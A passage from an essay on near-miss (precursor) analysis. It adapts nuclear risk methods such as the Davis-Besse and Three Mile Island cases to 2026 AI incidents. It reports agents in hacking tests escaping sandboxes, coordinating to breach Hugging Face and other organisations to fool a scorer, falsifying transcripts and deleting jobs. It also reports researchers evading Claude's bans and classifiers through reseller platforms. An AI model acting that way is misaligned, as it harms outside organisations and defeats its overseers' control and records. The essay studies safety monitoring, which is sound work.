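The analysts start from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a step-by-step method that some researchers want to adapt for AI, and change it to match the event. They set the failure probability to 1 for whatever failed and keep the usual probability for whatever was still available. This gives the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the same event would lead to core damage if it happened again. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

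To estimate the frequency of core damage, analysts can add up these probabilities and divide by the years of reactor operation:

frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T.

A near miss with a 10 per cent chance of core damage counts as a tenth of an accident. A thousand events with a one-in-a-million chance each together count the same as one event with a one-in-1,000 chance. The total therefore reflects severity, unlike an injury rate or prevalence.

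An event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how the method works. On September 24, 1977, the plant was running at 9 per cent power when a fault cut off the feedwater that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators saw the level rise in one part of the system, thought there was too much water, and shut the pumps off. After about 20 minutes, they realised what had happened and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The core was undamaged.

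Suppose a plant of this kind loses its feedwater once a year, the relief valve then sticks open one time in 50, and the operators then fail to save the core one time in 14. Core damage by this route would happen about once in 700 years of operation. The first two figures are illustrative. The third comes from the accident at Davis-Besse, where the feedwater had been lost and the valve had stuck open. The Commission's analysts later estimated the chance of core damage after those two failures at about 7 per cent, or one in 14.

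They scored two other events even higher, giving about 20 per cent to a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and about 10 per cent to a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978. Together the three events count as 0.37 of an accident. American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by early 1979, so these events alone imply core damage about once in 1,100 reactor-years, or once every 15 years with 70 reactors. The government's main risk study, published in 1975, had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years.

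The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the analysts did these calculations after they knew how the decade had ended. The nuclear industry also argued that the first estimates were much too high. Most of the total comes from three events, so the total depends heavily on whether the analysts judged those three correctly.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators again misread the rising water level and cut back the emergency pumps. This time the reactor had been running at almost full power, so the fuel was giving off far more heat. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve, and about half the core melted.

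Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, studied the Davis-Besse event and warned the company in February 1978 that operators needed clear instructions not to shut off the pumps too early. He added that the same mistake at a higher power level could damage the core. No such instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

Dunn could see the danger from one event, without a count of events or a fitted curve, but he needed to understand how the reactor worked, which safeguards had failed, and what had made the outcome harmless.

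It is hard to know which safeguards remain, however. The emergency pumps at Davis-Besse were nominally a working barrier. An analyst who assumed in 1977 that operators would leave them running would have calculated a small chance of core damage and been badly wrong. The event itself was evidence against that assumption, because the operators had turned the pumps off. A near miss can therefore show that a known barrier has failed and that another is weaker than people supposed, but only if someone looks for this evidence.

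### Reading luck as safety

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret near misses. Participants in one experiment read about a space mission and rated its manager's decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only through luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and more highly than after the failure.

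In another experiment, participants had to decide whether a rover on Mars should drive on in a dust storm or stop and wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely than the others to choose to drive on, even though everyone had the same information about the odds of serious damage.

The participants felt less at risk after safe drives, even though they already knew the odds and the earlier drives gave them no information about the next one. A safe outcome can be a good reason to feel safer when the odds are unknown. For example, someone who thinks the chance of a storm wrecking the rover is equally likely to be 40 or 10 per cent should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 to about 23 per cent after three safe drives.

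In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss drew attention to the harm that had almost occurred. For example, a homeowner whose house came through a hurricane undamaged may see no need for insurance. But if the same storm dropped a tree on the neighbour's empty car, the homeowner can more easily imagine someone sitting inside.

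Any company that hopes to learn from near misses needs more than a record of them. A case where the classifier failed but the user gave up can look like a success in a monthly report, just as Davis-Besse looked like an event that the operators had handled.

### When a small event is informative

These cases mostly fit one condition. A small event is informative about a large one when it lies on the causal path to the large one and analysts know which barriers remain. If every disaster of a certain kind has to pass through the small event, then

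frequency of disasters = f × q,

where f is how often the small event happens and q is the chance that it then goes on to a disaster.

For cuts and slips at a refinery, the q for explosions is practically zero, so even reducing f to zero would not make an explosion less likely. For vapour escaping from the stack, q was well above zero, so each release deserved an investigation. The total number of airline accidents combines events with very different values of q, including turbulence injuries and collisions at the gate, which would help explain why it is a poor guide to deaths.

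If the small event is on the path to the large accident, a fall in its frequency, f, means that the risk has fallen in proportion, as long as q, the probability that the event leads to the accident, has stayed the same. Analysts can draw this conclusion without knowing q. To say how large the risk is, they also need q, and for that they have to know the remaining barriers and how often each one fails. A company that halves its vapour releases while its fire protection decays enough to triple q has raised the risk by half.

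The mine data suggest that the condition is slightly too strict. A small event that is not on the path to a large one can still predict it if both have the same cause, such as bad management, although it can't show which accident to prevent.

Precursor analysis also suggests a different reading of Barnett's best example. In 1983 an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it at an abandoned airstrip without any deaths. Barnett says that many people found this more reassuring than horrifying. The landing was reassuring about the pilots, but an airliner without fuel is close to a crash, and a precursor analyst would ask how often other pilots in that situation would have an airstrip within reach.

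Most of what a moderation team counts resembles cuts and slips. A spam account or an insult is not a stage in making a biological weapon, so we learn almost nothing about q or f for such an attack by counting them. A jailbreak that gives a real user working instructions for growing a pathogen is such a stage. It raises one of the four factors in misuse risk, the chance of getting past the safeguards, to 1 for that attempt, as the stuck valve did at Davis-Besse.

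Nuclear analysts can test a pump thousands of times to learn how often it fails. There is much less evidence on how often the instructions from a jailbreak make the difference, or how often the person can carry out the attack. Attackers also adapt to repairs, unlike mechanical parts. A company could therefore rank jailbreaks by how far each one got, and it could treat a fall in their number as good news if it had kept looking equally hard. But it could not yet give them scores as precise as the 7 per cent for Davis-Besse.

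## What near misses involving AI systems have revealed

In 2026 AI companies began to publish cases that look like steps towards a catastrophe. Scientists had used Anthropic's models in research that could also serve a weapons programme, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. These cases are the basis of the second reply to the argument. On this view, people can learn whether safeguards work without waiting for a catastrophe, because smaller failures on the same path have already happened and monitoring built for ordinary abuse can catch them.

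The reply works only if companies notice such failures, and only if the failures really lie on a path to something much worse.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. To the company's knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries and does "not assert that they intended harm".

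| Research | What the classifier did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked all requests about the grant application | Later, editorial help with the results |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked high-risk work on stronger models | Study design, data analysis and editing, on the weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Did not block | A complete grant application in about an hour |
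| A library of animal venoms, and software to optimise toxins | Let most of the work through, by design | Help with building both |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let most of the work through, by design | Computational work and quarterly progress reports |

Anthropic explains what led it to the users only in the case of the mosquito-borne virus. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so staff investigated even though the block had worked. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

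Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the authorities and other AI companies. But the operator regained access within days, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude by other routes, and the research continued. As in Tumbler Ridge, the detection and the bans would count as successes under the usual metrics even though they did not stop the problem.

The bird-flu case is better evidence that a safeguard helped. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models. By Anthropic's own estimate, the weaker models gave limited help, mostly clerical. However, the researcher may have asked other companies' models the harder questions.

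The poxvirus application came through a reseller's account. That account's logins led to infrastructure that a banned group of accounts had also used, so account signals may have exposed the application. Its content did not trigger the classifier because it was about weakening a virus. But as Anthropic points out, knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity is equally useful to someone who wants to strengthen one.

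Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with notable potential for harm. Because the search selected users by their affiliation, it could find work that the classifier lets through by design. Investigators can also read 35 projects closely, which they could not do with a million flagged messages. But the search covered only one group of institutions, so it would have missed a lone attacker with no institution.

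### Whether these were near misses

Nobody has shown that any of these scientists was working towards an attack. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers tied to hostile states evade its controls, not that Claude-assisted attacks are imminent.

Anthropic also argues that a lack of stated harmful intent should not reassure anyone, because skilled actors hide their aims and some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

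This warning is fair, but it makes the cases harder to use as evidence. If a weapons programme and a civilian laboratory would have the same conversations with Claude, those conversations do not change the odds that a given user works for a weapons programme. A few details might shift the odds slightly. For example, the researcher who redesigned toxins told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, but a civilian scientist might do that to protect unpublished work or to avoid a block. Hiding one's location is even weaker evidence, because everyone who uses Claude from an unsupported country has to do it.

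A catastrophe could happen without bad intent if a virus that researchers have made more transmissible escaped from their laboratory. Anthropic mentions this danger in the bird-flu case. Such research is a real step towards disaster, whatever its purpose, but the likelihood of an escape depends on the laboratory's containment, which an AI company cannot observe. If Claude's help was mostly clerical, the research would probably have gone ahead without it.

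The cases are therefore clear failures of access control but doubtful near misses for an attack. They still show that real people with laboratories and expertise want these models badly enough to evade a ban, which capability tests cannot show because they measure only what a model can do for an imaginary user. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* blurs this difference. Anthropic wrote that tests provide evidence of capability but cannot show that anyone would use it for weapons, and the article applies that sentence to the cases.

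Anthropic's report describes a clearer near miss, though it involved conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours members asked Claude why. The group's purpose was plain and it had hardware, but a technical fault stopped the rocket after the safeguards had failed to. Anthropic found the group through an investigation into suspected weapons work and banned it, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

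### Agents that attacked real targets

Near misses involving misalignment are easier to recognise because nobody has to guess what a user intended. In each of these 2026 incidents, AI agents did something harmful that no person had asked for.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take control of a server inside the company | June 26 to July 4 | OpenAI's security monitoring, June 27 and July 5 | August |
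| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face) and July 21 (OpenAI) |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, July 23 and 24 | July 30 |
| Agents in a British government test act against real people and organisations | July 25 to 28 | The testers, through network monitoring | August 4 |

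The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, was the largest. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had set up a shared message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and took some private data.

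The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Their written reasoning shows that they realised the attack was out of bounds and unethical, and that they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It is also the main source on the warnings that came before July 7, and the three did not check its account of them.

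OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the review took two days, and Anthropic told the affected organisations on July 27. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* adds that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

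The UK AI Security Institute had an incident the same week. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In this case the testers had given the agents internet access on purpose. In the worst sequence, according to ai.rud.is, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project it had picked by mistake, and the project's maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Scientific American, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed further cases on the same day.

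These figures don't give a general rate of misbehaviour, because the British rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's and the two measure different things. The British figure is ten runs in 122, or 8 per cent, and covers any unsanctioned action on one difficult task. Anthropic's figure covers break-ins across a great many tasks. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or 0.004 per cent.

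Even the 8 per cent is an average over very different models. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the British test, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models the institute tested took none. If all seven models had an equal share of the runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about half of its runs.

### Who noticed, and what they made of it

Nobody found any of these incidents through metrics like prevalence or ban counts. Routine monitoring was much more useful. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in the company's security data. The British testers noticed unusual network traffic, and OpenAI's ordinary security tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. These cases support the reply's claim that tools built for common intruders can also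 catch rarer and stranger ones.

At OpenAI, people misjudged what the tools had found. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents in training started leaving each other messages in May. By late May an internal team had seen this and had also seen agents use the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 they discovered that agents had taken over a server, so they took it offline and fixed the weakness they knew of. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet.

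Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand what the messages between agents meant. As with Davis-Besse, someone in the organisation had seen the important information, but the people who needed it had not understood it. Staff fixed a software fault, but the agents still had impossible tasks and kept looking for ways round them.

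The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the likely attackers. This discovery came 55 days after agents had first used the internet without permission.

Anthropic's discovery of its three incidents depended on a competitor. The earliest dates from April, so at least one went unnoticed for close to three months, and a count of such incidents on July 22 would have been zero. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier containment work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most of these evaluations, the company had only checked a sample of records afterwards. Months of sampling had missed the incidents, but Anthropic found them in a day once it searched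 all the relevant runs.

In another case at Anthropic, an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, nobody was monitoring the agent or the employee who had started the task, and people found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had read something it shouldn't have and deleted nothing, probably nobody would ever have known. Companies are therefore more likely to learn about near misses that break something.

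The records may also be unreliable. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record so that it showed a different command from the one they had run. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. But a company that counts near misses by reading transcripts relies on records that the agents can sometimes change.

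When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a model with public weights instead. These false alarms could have delayed the investigation of the kind of event that safeguards exist to prevent, which is a more serious harm than annoyance.

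### What changed afterwards

The incidents changed decisions quickly. OpenAI stopped the hacking test on July 20, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had led the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and reports that the company delayed its frontier training runs. OpenAI is also spending much more on software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

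Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on the day it found signs that models had reached the internet, and it paused higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks. It built a classifier that ends a run and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment. It also searched its recent internal tests and found no escapes from its own enclosed environments, though models had used several faulty settings without compromising anything outside.

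Outside testers who work with less protected versions of OpenAI's models must now check beforehand that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution. The second check addresses a cause of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is attributes the change mainly to the British test, whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet seen, and notes that Anthropic thinks its own arguments probably still support "very low". So the company raised the rating as a precaution, which is a reasonable response to a surprise, but it means nobody calculated how much the incidents should change the estimate.

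### Cheating in training

The investigations also suggest that reward hacking, which is common, may be informative about rare incidents. Developers often train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and models often find ways to collect the reward without doing the work. Most instances are minor, such as looking up an answer online, and they are common enough to count.

OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the provided tools, had become more common as the run went on. The increase came before the attack, but one case is not enough to establish that the cheating caused it.

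To test the connection, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. It then put the model into simulations that drew on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated outside companies. In other tests, it gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

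This is better evidence of a link between frequent and severe events than anyone has produced for ban counts. Flawed training can produce both cheating and severe misbehaviour, even when the cheating is not a step in an attack, much as careless management at a mine can lead to both sprained ankles and deaths. If so, a fall in cheating would suggest that severe misbehaviour had also become less likely, provided that the fall came from better training.

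Nobody can yet use the link between cheating in training and dangerous behavior to estimate risk. Anthropic deliberately concentrated the bad environments, and another language model simulated the results of the model's actions. The experiment shows that a lot of cheating in training can make a model dangerous, but not how dangerous a small amount makes it. Anthropic also does not think cheating is the only cause of its incidents.

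The count of cheating can also be unreliable. In spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. During a month-long freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use, for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, a model may also learn to cheat in ways they don't detect, so the count falls without any improvement. Anthropic adjusted the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging undetected cheating.

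### Why nobody can yet score these events

A nuclear analyst would ask which barriers still stood between the event and a catastrophe, and how likely each was to fail. Investigators know a fair amount about the barriers that failed in the Hugging Face attack. The separation between agents and the limits on internet access both failed, and staff who saw the warnings did not stop the test.

Less is known about the protections that remained. OpenAI had switched off the ones that its customers' versions have, and it later measured how much they would have helped. With the standard ChatGPT software and instructions in place, the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold. An automated reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These figures are useful, but OpenAI obtained them for an incident it already understood, and the next one may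 look different.

As with the low power at Davis-Besse, part of what ended the attack was luck rather than a safeguard. Wijk and colleagues report that activity fell sharply from July 12 because many agents' runs had finished, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified, and because the agents had found little that helped them fool the scorer. If the runs had been longer or the files more useful, the attack might well have continued.

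To get from this event to a probability of catastrophe, an analyst could write

P(catastrophe | event) = w × r × s,

where w is the chance that the agents would pursue something that required serious harm to people, r is the chance that they would then reach a system able to cause it, and s is the chance that nobody would stop them in time. Suppose that reasonable experts put w between one in 10,000 and one in ten, r between one in 1,000 and one in ten, and s between one in 100 and one in two. The result could then be anything from one in a billion to one in 200. By the nuclear regulator's thresholds, the attack would be either far too minor to count as a precursor or serious enough to count as a significant one.

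These ranges are invented, but nobody has the evidence to narrow them much. The value of w is the least certain, because the agents were aiming for a good score on this occasion, and it is unclear what they would have done if getting one had required hurting someone. METR's questions for investigators of future incidents, as listed by The Decoder, include whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

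An investigation would also describe a system that no longer runs, because OpenAI locked away the model and rebuilt much of the environment. Its next model will have different abilities and tendencies, so the old values of w, r and s may not apply to it. A nuclear plant, by contrast, usually restarts with the same reactor after a near miss, so its analysts can ask what would happen if the event occurred again.

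In the biological cases, most of the remaining barriers are outside Anthropic, which can observe them only through what a scientist happens to mention to Claude.

For a company that tracked near misses instead of these probabilities, a fall in the count would have meant little in 2026. Models were changing every few months, and Anthropic's count went from zero to three in two days because the company had started looking. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and warned that it might be the last one. If later models are better at avoiding notice, the count of near misses could fall as the danger grows.

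### What companies have to report

Laws could make near misses easier to count by requiring companies to report them, but the main ones in force mostly cover harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

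The remaining kind, which can include a near miss, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not have happened in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. It happened during a test of hacking skill, not deception, but the agents falsified records to fool a scorer rather than the staff.

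The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident also depends on consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack that reached critical infrastructure but stopped before disrupting it would not meet that definition.

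Anthropic (2026) proposed similar rules for the United States in its *Advanced AI Framework*, with the same 15-day limit. Its list of reportable incidents is slightly broader than California's because it includes any theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. The proposal would keep the reports out of public records, so outside researchers could not use them to count near misses unless the government published totals.

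It is not clear that the two laws or Anthropic's proposal would have required Anthropic to report the break-ins it found in July, because nobody was injured and the models were not trying to deceive the company. The laws and the proposal also would not cover the five biological cases, in which nobody has shown that any harm occurred. The public knows about the break-ins and the biological cases because Anthropic chose to publish them.
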